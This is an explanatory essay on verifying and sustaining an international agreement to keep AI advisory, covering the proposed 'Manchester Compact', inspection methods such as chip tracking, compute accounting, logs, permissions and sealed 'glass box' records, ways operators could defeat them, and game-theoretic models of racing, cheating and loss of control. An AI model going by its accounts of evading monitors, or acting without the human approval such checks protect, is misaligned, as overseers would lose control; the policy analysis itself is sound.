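### The Manchester Compact and the positions of Washington and Beijing

Britain has now proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

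Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Neither the CCW talks nor the European rules on automated decisions deal with that danger, so the Compact could fill a gap. Its value will depend on whether "control" means that people must approve particular steps in AI research or only that governments endorse a principle. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so Britain may have no law of its own to offer as a model.

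The G20 also works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. President Trump's position leaves only a little room for agreement. According to Reuters, he said in early November he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Two days later the United States joined the consensus in Geneva on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

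The Chinese government sounds more worried than before, at least in its domestic statements. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

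China has committed to less abroad. In September its delegate to the CCW asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate without saying whether the result should be binding, and in October China abstained on the call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, described this to the news agency AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The ambiguity is especially unhelpful to Burnham because Trump has made American guardrails depend on how far they would let China get ahead.

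## Could anyone check that an AI system only advises?

An American president who accepts limits on AI only if China doesn't get far ahead would want evidence that China was keeping to those limits. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Countries do much of their checking on nuclear missiles by satellite. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on such remote methods. A missile silo is large, takes months to build and stays where it is, so a count made in March will probably still be right in April.

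Satellite images can't show whether an AI system is an adviser or an agent. Changing one setting can turn an adviser into an agent without altering the model or the chips, so an inspector's copies of the model from before and after the change would be identical.

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with large training runs and data centres, which are easier to find than an AI system that has gone from advising to deciding. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, concentrates on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that safety tests are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)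 also covers the use of finished models, but mainly where thousands of advanced chips run for months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be dangerous at a smaller scale. A treaty on advisory AI would have to cover a hospital or an artillery unit with a single server.

### What an inspector could look at

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
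| Chip counts and data-centre visits | How much AI hardware a country has declared, and where it is | What the hardware is doing | Yes, if the country admits inspectors |
| Records and signs of training | Whether a known data centre is training a large model | Whether a finished model advises or acts | Mostly as research |
| Logs of use | What went into a model and what came out | Whether a person judged the output before it took effect | Yes in companies, but not in a form that a hostile state couldn't falsify |
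| Network connections | Where the output goes | Whether a person or a program acts on it | Partly |
| Permissions in other systems | What the AI can do by itself at the time of the check | What it will be able to do an hour later | Yes, if the owner cooperates |
| Whistle-blowers, interviews and spies | Secret orders, and whether reviewers really review | Breaches known only to a few loyal people | Yes, but with unpredictable results |

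### Chips and data centres

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. They would visit data centres, compare the chips with the owner's list and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for secret data centres, because a country can spread one training run over many small sites. Wasil and colleagues mention that a country can also hide the sites by building them underground, pumping their heat into a large body of water, or placing them in a power plant to disguise their electricity use.

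Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay would limit how far away a chip could be. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answered a server in Singapore within five milliseconds would have to be within 500 km for the signal to get there and back. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device near Singapore answer for a chip in a different country.

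Chip counts can support a limit on the amount of computing, such as the caps on training and operation that Aguirre wants to build into the hardware, but not a rule about who makes decisions. They also leave out a lot of hardware that could run an agent. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of chip tracking for AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether people could use them to break an agreement. People clearly could use them to break an advisory treaty, since a small model on a gaming computer can send emails or delete files.

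### Training runs

One way to look for forbidden training is *compute accounting*. A data centre's operator declares what the chips did, and a verifier reruns random parts of that work to check that the results match. The verifier then works out whether the chip-hours left unaccounted for would be enough for a forbidden run.

Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, so a forbidden run that needed 2 million would have to be spread over almost six months to stay hidden. But a server with eight chips uses 5,760 chip-hours in a month, or 0.08% of the total, so the verifier would miss an agent running on it because its usage would fit easily within the unexplained 5%.

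Electrical measurements could help check what AI chips are being used for. Total power use is a crude sign, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that by itself it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, had reached 97–98% accuracy but caught as little as 43% of training when it was disguised in a way their examples didn't include.

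Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need a lower rate. The operator could also sabotage the detector while its alarm threshold is being set. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples used to set the threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no sign of a problem. The experiment used a single chip and a small model, and the hidden training didn't adapt to the detector.

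Even a perfect detector would not help much with an advisory treaty, because it treats running a finished model as permitted work, and advisers and agents both do that. A method that Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising has the same limit. They would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An order to pay an invoice is a few hundred characters of text, so it would pass easily.

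### Logs and network connections

An inspector would need records of an AI's use to find out what it does, and AI companies already keep many such records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen already have some commercial basis, including usage records and digital signatures that show which model requested an action and whether anyone has altered the request.

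These methods work best when the organisation running the model is honest. Ansari judged that only three of the twenty gave even partial protection against a state that runs models on its own computers. The other seventeen were inadequate, mostly because such a state can switch off the logging or falsify the logs.

A treaty could use separate devices, called *network taps*, to copy a sample of the data that passes between chips or in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines using these taps to check whether an operator's declarations are accurate and complete, but does not address whether the declared work is allowed. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between chips would require new hardware, and that the taps would be useless if the operator encrypted the data and kept the key.

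Suppose the engineers solve all this and an inspector has a perfect log. One line reads "Pay invoice 5521, €4,000". The line would be the same whether a clerk considered it and made the payment or a program passed it straight to the bank. The timing may reveal which happened, because if the model receives the message "payment complete" half a second later, nobody read its recommendation. The company could fool the inspector by programming a two-minute delay, but it would then lose the speed gained by removing the clerk and save only the clerk's wages.

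The inspector could also follow the cable to see whether it leads to a room of clerks or to the bank. That would work for one building, but Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a model's use means knowing about every copy of it. They suggest keeping the model inside a very secure data centre and watching everything that happens there. Ansari adds that inspecting individual requests to an AI would be legally difficult, because it is closer to reading people's messages than to auditing a company's accounts.

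### Permissions

An inspector might learn more from the systems an AI is connected to than from the AI itself. A bank, for example, knows which accounts can release a payment and which can only draft one. If the AI's account can only draft payments, and the bank is independent of the company using the AI, that is good evidence that the AI can't pay by itself. Ansari found that all four AI providers in the study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already offer ways to restrict what a model may do. In an army, however, one organisation usually controls the AI, the weapon and the records of who may fire it.

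Operators can also change the AI's permissions as soon as the inspector leaves, or the AI can use a person's login. A treaty could make both harder by requiring a person to confirm each serious decision on a separate physical device that the software can't operate. Some banks already require customers to confirm payments on a separate device. Such a confirmation would show that somebody pressed a button for each decision, but not that they had thought about it.

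### People who would know

People who work with an AI system may know things about it that no device can measure. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and governments have used both for decades. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million in rewards.

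Whistle-blowers are more likely to expose a breach if more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew about a breach had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people but only 5% with five. Five people could easily turn an AI adviser into an agent, and Baker and colleagues doubt that whistle-blowing would be reliable for such small-scale use. The number of people involved may also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

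But ending human approval creates witnesses that secret training doesn't, namely the people who used to approve the AI's recommendations. An inspector could interview ten clerks separately and ask each one about the last recommendation they refused, and why. Clerks who only click "approve" would struggle to answer, and the inspector could check the answers against the logs. Together with planted errors, such interviews are probably the best way to detect rubber-stamping. They only work if a country lets its staff speak freely, so Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers.

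Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the permission of the country they are watching. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each use their own agencies to check compliance, and would also receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. An agency might, for example, intercept an order to stop reviewing targets, but hesitate to publish the evidence because that could expose its source.

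### Counting actions against staff

An inspector can also look for a breach without examining the AI at all, by comparing the number of decisions with the number of people available to make them. The average time for each decision is

time per decision = total hours available for review / number of decisions

Suppose a bank's AI system handles 1.2 million loan applications and account closures in a month, and the bank has 40 reviewers who each spend 120 hours on review. That is 4,800 hours in total, or 14.4 seconds per decision. If a proper review takes at least two minutes, the reviewers can properly review at most 144,000 decisions, or 12%. People did not meaningfully decide the other 88%, whatever the bank's written procedures require.

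Failing this test is strong evidence of a breach, but an organisation could pass without complying. The US campaign against Iran could have passed because the armed forces employ so many intelligence staff. An organisation could also list idle employees as reviewers, or bundle a thousand actions into one plan and count it as a single decision. Anthropic would fail if every agent action counted as a decision, but would pass easily if only the release of a new model did. The treaty would have to define what counts as a decision before anyone could apply the test.

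Random checks would make false records riskier. An inspector could choose 100 decisions at random and ask who approved each one, when, and what information they had. If 5% of all decisions had no real approval, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance would be 63%. This works only if the inspector has a complete list of decisions and can recognise a fake approval. Bank customers can help complete a list of loan decisions, and satellites can help complete a list of air strikes.

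### Sealed records for weapons

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check who ordered an attack. Gubrud and Altmann belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. They accept that making a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and that inspectors could almost never prove that a weapon's software contained no such switch.

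Gubrud (2014) explains in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but possible to verify a duty to keep people in control. The army would then have to show that a person ordered an attack, instead of inspectors having to show that a machine could not have ordered it.

The system would work as follows:

1. The operator and the commander need personal codes, perhaps stored in physical keys, to use the weapon. The control console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands and the commands.
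2. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, calculates a *hash* of the recording. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the recording. The box stores the hash with the time.
3. The box sends this information to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes and times, but the army keeps the recordings.
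5. If somebody alleges that a weapon acted by itself, the army produces the recording. Inspectors check that it matches the hash and that the order came before the shot.

Armies might accept the inspections because the hashes reveal nothing about tactics or targets. But a hash proves only that nobody changed a recording after it was hashed. An army could stage a scene, or generate one with AI, and hash that instead. It would have to make the fake before the weapon fired, which was harder in 2013 than it is now.

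The design also suits weapons that return after use. Many of the drones in Ukraine explode on impact, which would destroy their glass boxes and leave inspectors with only the evidence from the console. Jamming could prevent the two boxes from communicating, and an army could keep unregistered weapons with no boxes.

Gubrud and Altmann expected that useful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. This is less reassuring now that armies can openly test much of the same software on drones whose pilots choose the target. They also acknowledge that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures. A country that feared losing a war might let its weapons choose their own targets and deal with inspectors afterward.

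A perfect record would not prove that the operator used any judgement. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, but a glass box can't show whether the commander met that requirement. If a person did order the strike on the school at Minab, a glass box could have confirmed it. The recording might also have shown investigators what that person saw, which the public has not yet learned.

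### What inspections give away

Even armies that intend to comply have another reason to refuse inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Information that proves compliance may also expose a country's other capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

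Verifying a treaty that keeps AI advisory requires evidence of how armies use their AI systems, which is the evidence they most want to hide. A count of missiles reveals little more than how many there are, but the logs of a targeting system like Maven would reveal what the United States planned to attack, what it knew about each target and perhaps how it found out.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. If the military version is hard to tell from the civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread in the armed forces and the economy, closer inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI has both problems, since the same model can plan a hospital's shifts or an air campaign.

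Baker and colleagues suggest having a computer do the inspection. Some chips offer *Confidential Computing*, which lets both sides approve a program and then run it on data they keep secret from each other. The program could report only "pass" or "fail". It could check that every strike had an approval and that at least five minutes had passed since the recommendation appeared, but not whether an officer had thought hard enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted this kind of technology to test models confidentially.

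Chip security is the weak point. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security component, and a rival state would have far more resources. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips could cost $120 billion. They believe states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but they expect people to get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

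Scher and Thiergart also think that most technical methods need years of work, and point out that inspectors with more access could often do without them. But more access reveals more secrets, so countries could verify more in the near future only by accepting the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman expect them to refuse.

### Models that anyone can download

All these methods assume that inspectors can find the AI. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The best ones are a few months behind the best closed models. Their developers can't recall them or see the logs when somebody runs them privately. Ansari concludes that a model running on a private machine with no outside supervisor gives a shared monitoring system nothing it can use, and relies on controlling the chips instead.

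But running a large model takes few chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips. A treaty that tracked every group of eight would have to inspect universities, hospitals and small companies, and would still miss smaller models on home computers.

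Developers could try to build compliance into the model. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Under an advisory treaty, such an agent might refuse to make a payment until it received a person's signed approval. Scher and Thiergart think that similar rules of behaviour are probably feasible for current models after a few years of research. However, users can retrain an open-weight model to drop the refusal. Limits in outside systems would survive retraining, so a bank could still reject a payment that no person had approved. Those limits would not stop an agent that works entirely on its owner's computers, such as one that designs AI experiments.

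A treaty could stop developers from publishing the parameters of future models, and inspectors could watch the few companies able to train the best ones. Copies of today's models would remain in use but fall further behind the newest systems. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can permanently prevent people from obtaining any particular AI ability, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see the role of verification as overseeing the newest systems while other people prepare defences. If developers keep releasing open-weight models at the present rate, those people will have only a few months.

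## Would rivals keep such an agreement?

Even if inspectors could detect every breach, a country might still cheat if it expected to gain enough before it was caught. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when cheating would benefit a country. This depends mostly on how much the cheater gains, how soon the other side notices, and whether the other side can still respond.

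### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose two rival countries face the same choice of whether to keep AI advisory or let agents act. The table gives one country's payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival keeps AI advisory | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps AI advisory | 3 | 0 |
| Country uses agents | 5 | 1 |

With these payoffs, the country does better with agents whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival uses agents. The rival reasons the same way, so both use agents and get 1, although mutual restraint would have given both 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

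Suppose agents are dangerous to the country that uses them, so that using them alone is worth 2 instead of 5. A country that is sure its rival will hold back then does better to hold back too, because 3 is more than 2. If the rival uses agents, the country still does better to use them as well. This is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The situation is stable if both countries hold back or if both use agents, so the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

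Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out what separates the two games. Their model is a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If one country hurries by neglecting safety and the other doesn't, the careful one wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both suffer a harm h. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

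(½ − x)(A − B) > h

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than h. The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while its rival is careful. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, that gain is 2. Both countries hurry if the harm is 1, but if it is 3, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

This model and most others like it are about building powerful AI, but the choice between advisers and agents also depends on the facts they consider: how large the advantage is, how much danger agents pose to their owner, and whether a lead lasts. These facts differ from one use to another. Missile defence looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because a warship that waits for human approval may sink, while the victims of a mistaken shot are often other people. Automating a nuclear launch offers so little advantage for the danger that several leaders have already promised to keep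 that decision under human control. In AI research, both the advantage and the danger may be enormous.

### How much danger is enough?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster must be before restraint becomes stable. Let W be the value of winning the race safely, D the damage if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the probability of losing control. If the rival holds back, building the AI is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. The race is therefore a stag hunt once

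q > W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of losing control is enough to cancel out the expected gain from winning, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that the risk would have to be well above 50% because a country can't retaliate once its rival has switched on a superior AI. According to the post, the fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on what a country would do if its rival held back.

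That is correct, but the fear of losing does affect how much trust an agreement needs. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that both sides have an equal chance if both race. Under those assumptions, a country does better to hold back only if the probability that its rival complies is above (1 − q)W/(qD). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), a 20% risk of disaster (q = 0.2) requires 44% confidence in the rival, but an 11% risk requires 90%. When the risk is just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in theory, but each side must be almost certain that the other will comply.

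Leaders may also value winning more than the post assumes. One commenter pointed out that a person who expects advanced AI to cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar conclusions about a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and measure its cost, C, against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about whether the technology is possible, their equations give these results:

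- Below a C of about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each stops if it trusts the other to stop.
- Above 8.9, each stops whatever the other does.

If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A clear lead gives the two sides different thresholds. If the leader would win 88% of races on equal terms, it stops regardless once C passes 1.4, but the country behind keeps gambling until C reaches 3.6.

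Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 to 2025. Trump's opposition to robust regulation suggests that the most important players may still put C fairly low.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes to a gloomier conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival carries on, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The formula leaves out the danger a country faces from its own AI, and that danger could turn the race into a stag hunt. The formula may still describe how some defence ministries think, since defeat by a rival seems more immediate than harm from their own AI.

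A treaty that kept AI advisory would still let AI advise on whether to keep the treaty. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle such games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister describes negotiations with a rival over limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

### Repeated play and late detection

Countries choose repeatedly, so even in a prisoner's dilemma, each can comply because it expects the other to stop complying if it cheats. Suppose both keep AI advisory until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both use AI agents permanently. Each period, a country gets c from mutual restraint, d from undetected cheating, or p after the agreement collapses, where d > c > p. It values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, and the other side discovers cheating after k periods.

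A country that always complies gets c, then δc, then δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A cheater gets d for k periods and p from then on, which adds up to

[d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good if c ≥ d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

With c = 3, p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the longest detection lag that the agreement can tolerate is as follows.

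| Payoff from cheating (d) | (d − c)/(d − p) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 13 | 0.83 | 1 period |
| 25 | 0.92 | None |

For example, when d = 5, 0.9⁶ is 0.53, which is above 0.50, but 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If a period is a month, inspectors who need half a year to find a breach would be fast enough when cheating is worth 5, but much too slow when it is worth 9.

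Impatient governments need even faster detection. If δ is 0.7, the tolerable lag for d = 5 falls from six periods to one. Roussel and colleagues note that the party in power in the United States also competes domestically, with a presidential election every four years, and may prefer a quick advantage to a benefit its successors would enjoy.

The victim of cheating on an advisory treaty can respond almost as soon as it finds out, which helps the agreement hold. A country that has scrapped its missiles needs years to rebuild them, but one that has kept its AI advisory still has the models and can give them permission to act within hours. This works well for tasks like paying invoices, where six months of faster payments give the cheater little lasting advantage, but badly for AI research, where six months of unsupervised agents might produce a much better model.

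### When a lead is permanent

The condition assumes that the cheater gets p after discovery. But if cheating for k periods wins a decisive, permanent lead, the cheater gets more than c in every period. No value of δ then makes compliance worthwhile, and a patient government has even more reason to cheat because it cares more about the later years of its lead.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently. If so, the threat of retaliation can't make restraint worthwhile, though the danger of losing control of AI still can, as in the stag hunt.

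Abraham and colleagues model part of this problem as a repeated game that ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Suppose hurrying has a net expected benefit of 1 if AGI arrives in that round. For countries to stay cautious, the ordinary progress made in a round without AGI must be worth more to each country when all are cautious than when it hurries alone. The difference must be at least 0.11 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, 1 if it is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%. So an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may collapse as it comes close.

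Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a further reason why agreements might weaken with age. In Gan's example, two countries pause the development of more capable AI while the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed at once, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waits two years before cheating needs only 5.7 months. The less time the other country has to respond, the more monitoring the agreement needs. After 18.9 months in this example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

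Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. At the start of the pause, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because the cheater would put a valuable agreement at risk. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

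Gan chose the payoffs behind all these figures for illustration, and the results are sensitive to them. In one variation, a renewed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That danger gives countries a reason to agree, but it also means the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

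### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without any agreement. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins the race. Its project then succeeds with probability s, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

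If nobody knows any team's ability, every team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Here, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety precautions, which could include human approval.

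An agreement needs inspections to show whether a rival complies, not how capable it is. This model suggests that inspectors should reveal as little as possible about capabilities, which armies and companies would also want for their own reasons.

### What everyone loses if everyone automates

All these games assume that mutual restraint is better than mutual use of agents, which isn't obvious for AI. In Sytsma's model, a country with agents grows much faster than one with only tools, and the model allows two countries to grow this fast at the same time. If they gain more from agents than they lose, neither needs a treaty. Supporters of a treaty must therefore explain why countries would be worse off if they all used agents.

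Loss of control over a powerful AI is one answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another, which doesn't require any AI to rebel or improve suddenly. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers who follow orders, which gives ordinary people some power even under a dictator.

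If competition leads companies and governments to hand the work to AI, they will no longer need people's labor. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent. Losses of economic and political influence also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to oppose laws protecting human workers. People could end up living comfortably but with little influence or, in a worse outcome, being outbid for land and energy by AI-run businesses.

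The steps in this chain are plausible, but nobody can yet measure how far it would go. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the wealth arrives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, though progress so far gives little reason to expect a halt.

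If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a treaty is more valuable but harder to get. People get the benefits of automation at once but lose influence slowly, and they may not notice the loss until they can no longer reverse it. Rulers may not share that loss. An AI official doesn't build a rival power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience, so a government might prefer a world where everyone automates even if its citizens would not.

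Keeping AI advisory would only partly protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still hold office but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass. Sharma and colleagues expect people working alone to face competition from people working with AI before they face it from autonomous agents. If the people working with AI follow its values instead of their own, human influence could shrink even if a person still approves every decision.

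### What earlier treaties achieved

The general record of treaties is poor. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 best. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. When other treaties had an effect, they worked mainly by changing what governments considered normal, and less through slow legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make these other treaties work better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) draws the same lesson for policymakers.

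The success of trade agreements fits the detection-lag condition, because an exporter notices a new tariff immediately and its government can reply with its own. But an average over so many kinds of treaty is weak evidence about any one ban, and researchers can't observe the war that would have happened without the ban. Four weapons bans are closer comparisons.

| Ban | Value to armies | Checks | Result |
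|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Uncertain | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Limited for modern armies | Declarations and inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Small | None | No confirmed use in war |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | High for countries that fear invasion | Mostly self-reporting | Members destroyed over 55 million mines, but five have left |

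The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for stopping a weapon before it spreads, but it was also the easiest, because armies had hardly begun to use these lasers and had other ways to attack the same soldiers. The chemical weapons ban is stronger evidence, because countries gave up large stocks and let inspectors check. But neither inspections nor the threat of punishment stopped Syria from using chemical weapons when its government was fighting for survival.

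The biological weapons ban shows what can happen when cheating takes a long time to detect. It took effect in 1975, but Western governments had no inside account of the main Soviet programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. If a period is a year and the other payoffs are as before, rivals would keep an agreement with a 14-year detection lag only if cheating were worth less than about 3.6, compared with 3 for complying, and the Soviet leadership evidently valued it more than that.

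In the landmine case, countries left the treaty openly. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal in 2025, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. The treaty required only six months' notice. These countries had complied for years, but withdrew when they felt threatened by Russia, which borders all five, never joined the ban and had used mines heavily in Ukraine.

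An agreement to limit AI agents would be harder to keep than one limiting any of the four weapons. AI agents are useful every day, in civilian life as well as in war, and a secret switch from adviser to agent could be at least as hard to detect as a hidden biological laboratory.

### Making cheating more expensive

Punishment can make up for slow detection. If cheating is worth 9, the agreement in the earlier example can survive a detection lag of only two periods. But if sanctions would lower the payoff after collapse from 1 to −3, then (d − c)/(d − p) falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the agreement can survive a lag of six. Sanctions deter cheating only if the potential cheater believes the other side will impose them, and they also hurt the country that imposes them.

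**Trade measures** have the best record. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the treaty has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Companies also had substitutes for those chemicals, but there may be none for AI agents. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but a car designed by an AI looks the same whether or not a person approved the design. Trade measures could still target companies or countries that refused inspections.

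**Controlling chip supply** would slow a cheater without anyone having to inspect its software. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends that to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas extends it to 14.9 months, so protecting research secrets causes a longer delay. Neither measure would do much against an agent that runs on chips its owner already has.

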